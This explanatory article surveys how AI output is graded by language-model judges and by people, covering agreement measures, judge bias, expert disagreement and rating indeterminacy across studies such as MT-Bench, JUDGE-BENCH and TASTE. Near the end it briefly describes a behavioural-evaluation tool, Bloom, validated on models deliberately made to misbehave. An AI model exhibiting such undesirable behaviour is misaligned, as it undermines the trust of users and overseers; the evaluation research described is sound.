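# Automated grading and human review in the evaluation of AI systems

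## What it means to grade AI output by machine or by people

To evaluate an AI system, researchers give it a set of tasks and grade what it produces. Some tasks are trivial to grade. On a multiple-choice exam, for example, a short program can compare the system's choices with an answer key. But much of what people now ask of AI systems, such as essays, medical advice, research reports and working software, has no answer key. Two good answers to a patient's question may have hardly a sentence in common, and an answer in which every statement is true may still leave out an important warning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a grader of clinical text has to decide whether it is complete, fits the clinical context and is safe to use, as well as whether its facts are right.

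Even code, which a computer can run against tests, can be only partly graded that way. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An attempt may be partly right, and to give partial credit a grader has to read the code and decide whether it implements what the paper describes.

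The grader can be a person, either an expert or a crowdworker, or an automated judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade the output of AI systems. Using a language model this way is often called "LLM-as-a-judge".

Human grading is slow and expensive. Grading a single PaperBench attempt took a human expert tens of hours. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts needed over an hour per comparison. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. At that top rate, a five-minute label costs about $42.

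Automated judges cost far less than human graders. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading a full PaperBench submission, which involves hundreds of separate verdicts, costs about $66. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for automated grading, reports a cost of $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on single criteria, or about two cents each. Shorter texts cost even less to grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts for general-purpose language models. These tasks differ too much for an exact ratio, but a medical specialist costs at least a thousand times as much as an automated judge.

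### From word overlap to language-model judges

Researchers wanted a cheap way to grade output automatically before language models existed. Translation researchers got one in 2002 with BLEU, which counts how many of the word sequences in a system's translation also occur in reference translations. A penalty for very short outputs stops a system from scoring well with a few safe words. *CodeBLEU* (2020), a paper that adapts the measure to program code, credits BLEU with speeding up translation research because it let developers tune their systems automatically. ROUGE, a similar set of measures, became the standard for summaries.

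Word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. If the reference sentence is "The patient should not take aspirin", the output "The patient should take aspirin" reverses the meaning using only words from the reference, while "Aspirin is unsafe for this patient" is correct but shares only two words with it. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) lists this failure to detect errors of meaning among BLEU's known limits and notes that people may prefer the translation with the lower score, although it also cites studies in which BLEU tracked human judgement very closely.

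From 2023, capable chat models made another method possible, in which an evaluator describes the desired quality in ordinary language and asks a model whether the text has it. MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers GPT-4 graded, helped to establish the practice. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers used an automated judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Over the six years studied, the share with human grading fell from 51% to 43%. However, papers that used a judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human grading too, after adjustment for year, task and venue. Older measures also remained in use, and 87% of the papers devoted to machine translation used BLEU.

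### How an automated judge works

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a system's summaries of news articles contain claims that the articles do not support. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* reproduces a prompt for this task from an early study. The prompt begins with "Decide if the following summary is consistent with the corresponding article", followed by an explanation of "consistent", both texts and a request for a yes or a no. If a city council voted to buy 40 buses in the article but 40 electric buses in the summary, a good LLM judge returns "no", because nothing in the article supports "electric". A script records the "no" as a 0, runs the same prompt on the next summary, and at the end reports the share of summaries that passed.

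Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, a guide to documenting automated judges, list the usual parts of such a prompt. In the example they look like this:

| Part | Purpose | In the summary example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Gives the model a standpoint, such as that of an experienced editor | Absent |
| Instructions | State the task | Decide whether the summary is consistent with the article |
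| Criteria | Name the quality to grade | Consistency |
| Definitions | Fix what the criterion means | The article supports everything in the summary |
| References | Supply material to check against, often a model answer | The article |
| Input | Supplies the output to grade | The summary |
| Output | Fixes the form of the verdict | "Yes" or "no" |

Anyone can turn this judge into a different one by rewriting a line or two of its prompt, without retraining it. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that this ease encourages careless set-ups. For instance, studies that use judges to grade summaries rarely specify what kind of summary they mean or what readers would use it for.

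The example uses pointwise grading, in which the judge scores one output on its own. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two outputs and chooses the better one. Yan recommends pointwise grading for fairly objective questions, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and pairwise grading for qualities like tone or persuasiveness, where studies have found pairwise verdicts more stable and closer to human judgments. This is plausible, since most people find it easier to pick the more persuasive of two letters than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. But pairwise grading doesn't measure absolute quality, so if both answers are dangerous, the judge will still choose one of them.

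A grader, whether a machine or a person, can score by overall impression or with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points. The PaperBench rubrics are an extreme case, with 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements across the 20 papers. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the rubric, the requirement and the ten most relevant files from the submission, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The requirements form a tree in which each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a branch has two requirements with weights 3 and 1 and the submission meets only the first, the branch scores 75%.

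A rubric shows where an output failed, and Li and colleagues judge that prompts asking for general "quality" are less likely to yield clinically interpretable grades. But writing a rubric takes work (each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, with help from an author of the original paper), and the grade won't reflect anything the rubric's writers left out. A grader who goes by overall impression may notice what a rubric omits, but the score alone doesn't show why it was given.

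### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers test a judge by comparing its grades with the ground truth, which is the grade the evaluation is meant to recover. The ground truth is usually expert human judgement or a known correct answer. Human grades may themselves be a flawed standard, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues, but the definitions below treat them as correct.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, had people re-grade 450 answers that an automated judge had already marked. The human graders saw the question, the correct answer and the system's response, but not the judge's verdict.

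| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 203 | 22 | 225 |
| Judge: wrong | 9 | 216 | 225 |
| Total | 212 | 238 | 450 |

The **agreement rate** is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict: here 419 of 450, or 93%.

High agreement can mean very little. Imagine two graders who each pass 90% of items at random, without reading them. They both pass an item with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree on 82% of items. **Cohen's kappa** subtracts what chance alone would produce:

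κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random graders, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0, which means chance-level agreement. Perfect agreement gives 1. In the LongDS-Bench audit, the judge passed exactly half of the answers, which puts chance agreement at 50% and kappa at 0.86. The gap between the agreement rate and kappa can be much wider. Li and colleagues cite a healthcare study with an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

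**Sensitivity** is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 203 of 212, or 96%. **Specificity** is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 216 of 238, or 91%. It is useful to keep the two separate because a judge can do well on one and poorly on the other. Yan notes that in early tests of the summary prompt above, GPT-3.5 passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries but caught only 30% to 60% of the inconsistent ones. If nine summaries in ten were consistent, a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 30% would still agree with people 88.5% of the time, while missing 70% of the inconsistent summaries.

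**Correlation** measures whether outputs that people score higher also get higher scores from the judge. It applies to scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use the rankings. A judge that gives every output exactly one point more than people do has a perfect correlation with them but an agreement rate of zero.

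That judge also has a **judge bias** of one point. Judge bias is the average automated score minus the average ground-truth score for one evaluated system. In the LongDS-Bench sample, the judge passed 50.0% of answers and people passed 47.1%, so the judge bias was +2.9 percentage points.

Some of these figures depend on how the researchers drew the sample, which was half answers the judge had passed and half answers it had failed. If the judge had passed only 20% of the full set, with the same error rates among passed and failed answers, sensitivity would be about 85%, specificity would be about 98%, and the bias would change sign, to −1.2 points.

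The size of the bias also depends on the system under evaluation, even when the judge's error rates stay fixed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the expected share of outputs that a judge passes as

expected pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term covers good outputs that the judge rightly passes, and the second covers bad ones that it wrongly passes. Their example is a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 50% of a system's answers are correct, the judge passes 60% on average. If 90% are correct, it passes 84%, so a real improvement of 40 points shows up as 24. If 75% are correct, the two kinds of error cancel and the bias is zero, although the judge still gets 15% of its verdicts wrong.

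### Ungrounded scores and the choice between graders

An automated score is ungrounded when researchers report it without checking how it relates to the human judgement it stands for. Such scores are common. Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used an automated judge, only 254, or 37%, explicitly compared it with human grades. Another 179 had both kinds of grade but reported no comparison, though one was probably possible in about three quarters of them, where the judge and the people had graded at least one criterion in common. The 37% may understate how often judges are checked, since it would exclude papers that relied on someone else's earlier check of the same judge. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes researchers routinely treating raw judge scores as estimates of a model's quality, without a correction or a confidence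 interval.

An ungrounded score may be accurate, but nobody can tell whether it is, and grading more outputs does not help. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a system's answers experts would accept, and the true share is 50%. Having experts grade 100 answers at $42 each costs $4,200 and gives an estimate with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 points. An automated judge can grade 10,000 answers at two cents each, for a total of $200, and reduce the margin to about 1 point. But with the judge from Lee and colleagues' example, the estimate would be about 60%, and a million more automated grades would narrow the margin without correcting the error. To get within 1 point of the true share using experts alone, the developer would need about 9,600 human grades, at a cost of about $400,000.

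So the developer can have a precise estimate of what may be the wrong quantity, have an imprecise estimate of the right one, or pay a great deal for a precise estimate of the right one. The developer can avoid this choice by combining the two kinds of grade. The judge grades every output, people grade a small random sample of the same outputs, and comparing the two sets of grades shows how far the judge is off and in which direction. The developer can then correct the automated score, for example with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method built for this purpose, or rewrite the judge's prompt and test it again.

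Combining machine and human grades reduces the amount of human grading needed but doesn't eliminate it. Unell and colleagues observe that checking an automated judge is limited by the same shortage of human labels that the judge was supposed to relieve. How many labels to collect remains an open question. Ten would probably be enough to expose a judge that passes everything, but not to tell clearly whether a more careful judge has a bias of two points or ten.

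## How often automated judges agree with human graders

Published agreement rates between automated judges and human graders range from chance level to well above 90%. Much of this variation comes from the task, who the human graders are, and how researchers handle ties.

### Where the figure of 85% comes from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential study of how often automated judges agree with people. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six chatbots answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4, then the strongest available, to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as an assistant. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

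GPT-4 saw each pair twice, once in each order, because language models often favour whichever answer comes first. If it chose a different winner the second time, the researchers recorded a tie. They then calculated agreement in two ways, with and without ties. For the first turn of each conversation, the results were:

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two random graders | 33% | 50% |
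| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |

The well-known 85% agreement rate between GPT-4 and human graders excludes every comparison that either one called a tie. GPT-4 and a person judged the same pair of answers 1,343 times, and both picked a winner in 859 cases. The published percentages imply that they agreed on only about a third of the other 484. With ties included, the agreement rate is 66%, which is the more relevant figure for anyone who needs a verdict on every pair.

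Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. Zheng and colleagues ran a second comparison on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time, Claude-v1 53% and GPT-3.5 54%. Without ties, the figures were 87%, 84% and 83%, which makes the three look almost equally good. These higher figures cover only the comparisons in which both the judge and the user picked a winner, which were 63% of the total for GPT-4, 48% for Claude-v1 and 51% for GPT-3.5.

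GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, which can happen when a judge tends to side with the majority. Suppose each person votes with the majority on 90% of questions, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with each person 90% of the time. On these assumptions, a judge with 85% agreement exceeds the human rate but still sides against the majority on about 6% of questions.

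The 85% figure is also an average that depends on which chatbots the researchers compared, and some pairs were very unequal. When two chatbots were close in quality, GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of the comparisons where both picked a winner. They agreed on nearly all of them when one chatbot was much better than the other. A developer comparing two versions of the same product will probably see agreement closer to 70%.

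When GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 write its own solution first and use it as a reference while grading, which cut the failures to 3 in 20. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably do much better on these questions, but the experiment shows that a model that can solve a problem may still misgrade someone else's attempt.

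### Agreement depends on the task

MT-Bench covers only the comparison of chatbot answers. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of tasks in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They combined 20 existing datasets of human grades, with more than 70,000 items in all, into JUDGE-BENCH and had 11 language models grade the same items. They prompted the models with the original human graders' instructions where these were still available.

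The researchers used Cohen's kappa for tasks with categories, such as safe or unsafe, and Spearman's correlation for tasks graded on a scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, at 0.50, and tied for the highest average kappa, at 0.28. But these averages are a poor guide to any one task, as a selection of GPT-4o's results shows. Where the data allowed it, the last column compares one person's grades with the group's pooled grades, as a rough ceiling for the model's agreement.

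| What the judge graded | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Following instructions, with items designed to mislead | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning in solutions to school maths problems | Correlation | 0.82 | – |
| Generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
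| English–German translation, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translation, 2023 | Correlation | 0.22 | – |
| Chatbot small talk (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o did about as well as a person would on summaries. It did better than a person would on recipes, presumably because, like GPT-4 on MT-Bench, it tracked the group's average more closely than a typical member did. On small talk, its kappa was close to zero. The difficulty of the task can't explain this, because people agreed fairly well with one another.

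Agreement was worst on safety, where some kappa values were negative, meaning that the judge and the human graders agreed less often than they would by chance. Models often responded to sensitive material with an explanation or a refusal instead of a label, and the researchers filled each gap with a random label. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, which explains part of the poor agreement but not values as low as −0.24. The people who graded these conversations also agreed poorly with one another, so it isn't clear which labels a good judge should have matched.

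The two translation results show that an old validation may not hold for newer data. With the same judge and languages, the correlation is 0.63 on the 2020 data and 0.22 on the 2023 data. One possible reason is that translation systems improved between those years, leaving smaller differences for a judge to detect.

No model was best at everything, and the usual ways to improve a prompt, such as adding examples or asking the model to reason step by step, did not reliably help. All the models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect the models are biased in favour of machine-generated text, which would matter because evaluators mostly use automated judges on machine output. But the two kinds of text mostly came from different datasets with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap.

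### Experts and everyone else

In the JUDGE-BENCH tasks graded on a scale, every model's grades correlated better with non-experts' grades than with experts' grades, but the two groups had graded different datasets. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* by having experts and non-experts grade the same items.

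In one study, researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. GPT-4, acting as the automated judge, and ten crowdworkers per field with no special training also chose between the answers. Ties were not allowed, so random choices would agree half the time.

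| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 80% | 80% |

If the researchers had used only crowdworkers, the judge's agreement with humans would have looked about as high as on MT-Bench, but its agreement with experts was much closer to chance. Telling the judge to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with experts by 4 points in each field and lowered its agreement with crowdworkers by the same amount. With 25 questions per field, 4 points is one question. The gap between the judge's agreement with crowdworkers and with experts is four or five times as large, and the researchers found it statistically significant.

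The graders' explanations of their choices give some idea of what the judge was missing. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to repeat details from the answer as reasons for preferring it. It also treated more detail as greater clarity, while the experts preferred short, plain answers. Some psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm or frighten a patient.

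Szymanski and colleagues also measured agreement on specific qualities. The judge agreed with dietitians 80% of the time on professional standards but only 56% of the time on accuracy. It agreed with psychologists 64% of the time on professional standards and 80% of the time on accuracy. Each figure is based on roughly ten questions, so the differences may be noise.

Two research groups have suggested why automated judges might resemble lay people, but neither tested its explanation. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers train chat models mostly on the preferences of non-experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts rely on surface features of a text, which language models also pick up easily.

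The judges in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and models have become far more capable since then. But newer judges can still fall short of experts. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the automated judge agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI made the same comparison with physicians for HealthBench, its medical benchmark. The gap between judges and experts is wider in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

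Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

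The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and the weakest did so about 41% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated indirectly that researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. Many pairs combined proposals from different prompts, and often no second researcher had scored both, so they compared scores from two other researchers, one for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The models' results have a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance and the order of the models below it is mostly meaningless.

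Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where guessing should get about nine. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite grading instructions not to. When the researchers removed the prompt, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. This is somewhat encouraging, because a judge that consistently applies the wrong criterion is easier to fix than one that guesses, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

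Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had made a serious effort. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The published schedule supports the ten-minute estimate. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts a fairly quick expert opinion, and more time might change both the human and the automated verdicts.

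Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 92 pairs are therefore the clear cases, and many of the others had no shared expert verdict for a judge to match.

### From single verdicts to scores

An evaluator often needs only the system's overall score to be right, or the better system to come out ahead, even if some verdicts are wrong. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) studied how agreement on single answers relates to scores and rankings. They chose trivia questions with known answers so that human disagreement would hardly matter. Nine language models each answered 400 questions, and thirteen judges marked the answers right or wrong. Eleven judges were language models and two were simple text-matching rules. In a check on 1,200 answers, individual human graders agreed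 with the majority verdict of three graders 98.5% of the time.

Besides the agreement rate, the researchers used Scott's pi, a close relative of Cohen's kappa. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the human graders reached 96. Only GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B came close, with values in the high 80s. The smaller Llama-3 8B had an agreement rate above 80% but a pi of only 59.

Even the three best judges gave some systems a score up to 5 points away from the human score, and judges with an agreement rate above 90% could be more than 10 points off. An agreement rate averaged over several systems can hide a much lower rate on one of them. If a judge disagrees with a person on 8% of one system's answers, its score for that system can be off by at most 8 points, and only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. But a judge that agrees with people on 95% of the answers from eight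 systems and 80% of those from a ninth averages 93%, and its score for the ninth could be off by 20 points.

Some judges with poor agreement still ranked the systems very well. One of the two simple rules marks an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Its pi was only 64, but its ranking of the nine systems had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, as high as GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral 7B, a small language model with a pi of 66, reached 0.98. These judges made many mistakes, but at similar rates for every system, so the order changed little. The nine systems also ranged in size from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, which should make them easier to rank. If two systems are only 3 points apart, an error of 5 points on one of them can reverse their order, even if the judge's agreement rate is high.

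Judges had trouble with answers too vague to be clearly right or wrong, and they tended to be lenient. But many sometimes rejected an answer that matched the reference word for word.

A small evaluation shows the opposite combination, a nearly perfect average but only moderate agreement on single answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that tells university students how to postpone an exam. Three people graded its answers to 43 questions on groundedness (whether the university's documents support the answer) and correctness (whether it is accurate), each on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 graded the same answers with the same rubric and three worked examples. Four questions have no groundedness grade because a filter blocked them before the chatbot could look anything up.

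| | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 39 | 43 |
| Average human grade | 1.632 | 1.240 |
| Average automated grade | 1.667 | 1.442 |
| Judge bias | +0.035 | +0.202 |
| Exact matches | 28 (72%) | 18 (42%) |
| Cohen's kappa, judge and people | 0.400 | 0.144 |
| Cohen's kappa, average pair of people | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The kappa here penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, so when the human grader gives a 2, a judge's score of 1 lowers kappa less than a 0 does.

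On groundedness, the judge's average grade differed from the human graders' average by only 0.035 points, although they gave different grades to 11 of the 39 answers. The averages can be this close because differences in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if the judge had graded six answers one point higher than the people did and five one point lower, its total would have been one point higher and its average only 0.026 points higher.

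The judge's errors cancelled out less on correctness. The judge and the human graders differed on 25 of 43 answers, and the judge's total was nearly 9 points too high. If every difference was a single point, the judge scored about 17 answers too high and about 8 too low.

Whether such errors matter depends on what the grades are for. A university that only wants to know how well grounded the chatbot's answers are on average could use the automated figure, at least for this version of the chatbot. The judge is much less useful for finding the ungrounded answers and fixing them. With so few answers, the automated average may also be this accurate partly by luck. If the judge graded a single answer two points too high, the average would rise by 0.05, which is more than the entire gap.

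Farinas and colleagues then graded a second version of the chatbot, which ran the same model at full precision on a different service. The human average for correctness rose from 1.240 to 1.434. The judge's average over three runs was 1.481, only about 0.04 above its grade for the first version. Because the judge overrated the first version more than the second, its scores showed only about a fifth of the improvement that human graders found. Someone who relied on the judge would have concluded that the first version, which was cheaper, was almost as good.

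Averages and rates matter especially in behavioural evaluations, which measure how often a model does something undesirable. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present an Anthropic tool that takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it occurs and how severe it is. They report that the tool's results correlate strongly with their own hand labels. This supports using the tool to compare transcripts or models, but doesn't by itself support the reported frequency, because a judge can rank transcripts correctly and still draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in the wrong place.

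Gupta and colleagues also found that Bloom reliably distinguishes ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The right answer in this test is known in advance, so no one has to grade a transcript to establish it. But a model made to misbehave may do so more blatantly than one that picked up the behaviour by accident, which would make the test easier than the real task.

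### What a comparison with people can establish

A comparison with human graders can show that a particular judge, with a particular prompt, is good enough for one task and one set of systems. It works well for that purpose, provided the human graders are the kind of people whose opinions the evaluation is meant to reflect and the researchers report results for each system as well as the average. Researchers should also report how often people agree with each other, because an agreement rate of 66% would be poor on trivia questions, where people almost always agree, but respectable on MT-Bench with ties included.

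A judge that agrees with human graders on one system may not agree with them on the next. Thakur and colleagues found that one small judge, Gemma 2B, scored some systems well above the human graders and others well below. Someone who had tested it only on the first group would have corrected its scores for the second in the wrong direction. It is also hard to predict whether a judge will do better or worse as systems improve. The MT-Bench results suggest it will do worse, because agreement falls as the systems being compared become more alike, and leading systems are often similar. But Farinas and colleagues found the reverse for correctness: kappa was 0.144 on the worse version of their chatbot and 0.463 on the better one. A developer who changes a system substantially should therefore have people grade a fresh sample.

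Comparing an automated judge with human graders also can't reveal errors they share. Bavaresco and colleagues note that the two may appear to agree only because similar biases affect both. If the graders and the judge both accept a confident but false medical claim, the comparison counts that as a success.

An automated judge's agreement rate can also fall because the judge is right where human graders are wrong. Suppose people mark 90% of answers correctly, a judge marks 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 86% of answers (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). A second judge that copied every human mark, including the mistakes, would agree on 100% but be only 90% accurate.

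When a person's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. People said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of the original disagreements were therefore probably human mistakes. But people can also abandon a correct answer after reading a fluent explanation, and distinguishing the two requires items whose right answer is known independently of any grader's opinion.

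## How reliable human graders are

People who grade the same AI output often disagree, for different reasons. A grader may make a mistake because they are careless or the subject is too hard for them. Vague instructions may lead two careful graders to answer different questions. Graders who understand both the output and the instructions may still disagree because more than one grade is defensible.

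Human graders can disagree because of mistakes, unclear instructions or different preferences. If three people rate how helpful a chatbot's advice on back pain is, one might miss a wrong dose, another might lower the score because the answer is long without knowing whether length counts, and the third might prefer gentle advice to blunt advice. A more careful grader would catch the dose, and better instructions would settle whether length counts, but neither would show that gentle advice is better.

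### Mistakes that graders share

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether crowdworkers notice the errors that matter. They graded 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, and another gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

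Inattention can't explain this. The researchers had included some texts that answered a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these below the text shown beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced texts, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text's facts wrong. Hosking and colleagues suspect that graders form a general impression first, which then influences their answers on specific points.

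In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers grading the texts. They also carefully checked a subset of the texts themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. They even reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The researchers' checks were not neutral, since they knew what they were testing, and the models are long out of date. But the weakness is in the readers, and it probably still matters because today's models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right.

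Agreement between crowdworkers would not reveal this problem. If a confident tone misleads most of them in the same way, they will agree with each other, and hiring ten instead of one will not correct the error.

Some crowdworkers may also have a chatbot do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. Fewer may use one when they only have to pick the better of two answers instead of writing. When workers do use one, the evaluator pays for a human grade and gets an automated one. This also makes automated judges look better, because comparing them with "people" then partly means comparing one language model with another.

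### How consistent experts are

Experts also disagree about long or technical AI output. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists gave verdicts on each of 908 points. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a point was correct, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.28 because the scientists considered most points correct. If both scientists in a pair rejected points equally often, these figures imply that each rejected about 11%, and that when one rejected a point, the other did so only about 36% of the time. The high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that experts can agree on which points are wrong. They agreed 59.9% of the time on how significant a point was, choosing from three options.

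*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has a much larger sample, with 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. For each pair, three experts from a pool of 16 each chose the better report. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (0.50 on a scale like kappa's) than on the arts (0.35), which suggests that some of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

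Radiologists also disagree, even on a three-point scale. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), they scored reports as acceptable, containing a minor error, or containing a clinically significant error. Their agreement was 0.44 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They agreed slightly less about the original reports than about the AI-generated ones, so the AI was not the cause of the disagreement.

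Experts can disagree by more than the difference an evaluation is meant to detect. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents with and without added "skills" on a lung cancer research task. Two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the average gap between the two kinds of agent was 0.39 points. A large enough sample would show whether a gap of that size is real, but in a small sample it could easily be noise. The paper presents its findings as exploratory.

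### When several grades are defensible

A single grader may think that two grades are equally correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this **rating indeterminacy**. It arises when graders lack context or when the instructions don't fully define the quality they are grading. For example, the comment "Nice work, genius" is an insult if the writer is being sarcastic and a compliment otherwise. A grader who has to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" cannot record that both answers seemed equally reasonable.

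Forcing graders to choose one answer loses information that more graders can't restore. If half of the graders firmly consider a comment toxic and half firmly consider it harmless, 50% of the votes are for "toxic". A comment that every grader finds unclear and labels at random also gets about 50%. To distinguish the two cases, the evaluator has to ask each grader for every answer they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. They prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, for instance by a "maybe" option that graders must choose whenever both answers fit.

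Forcing graders to choose between two labels can also make a good automated judge look bad. Suppose a person and an automated judge would label 1,000 comments identically if "unclear" were an option, and both would label the same 300 unclear. If they have to choose, and the person labels those 300 "not toxic" while the judge labels them "toxic", they will agree on only 70% of the comments. A judge that is less accurate on the clear comments could get a higher agreement rate by labeling the unclear ones "not toxic", as the person does.

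Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 grading tasks with, in the published version, nine commercial language models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice grades performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In one toxicity task with eight models, the judge that ranked best by response sets ranked second to last by forced choice.

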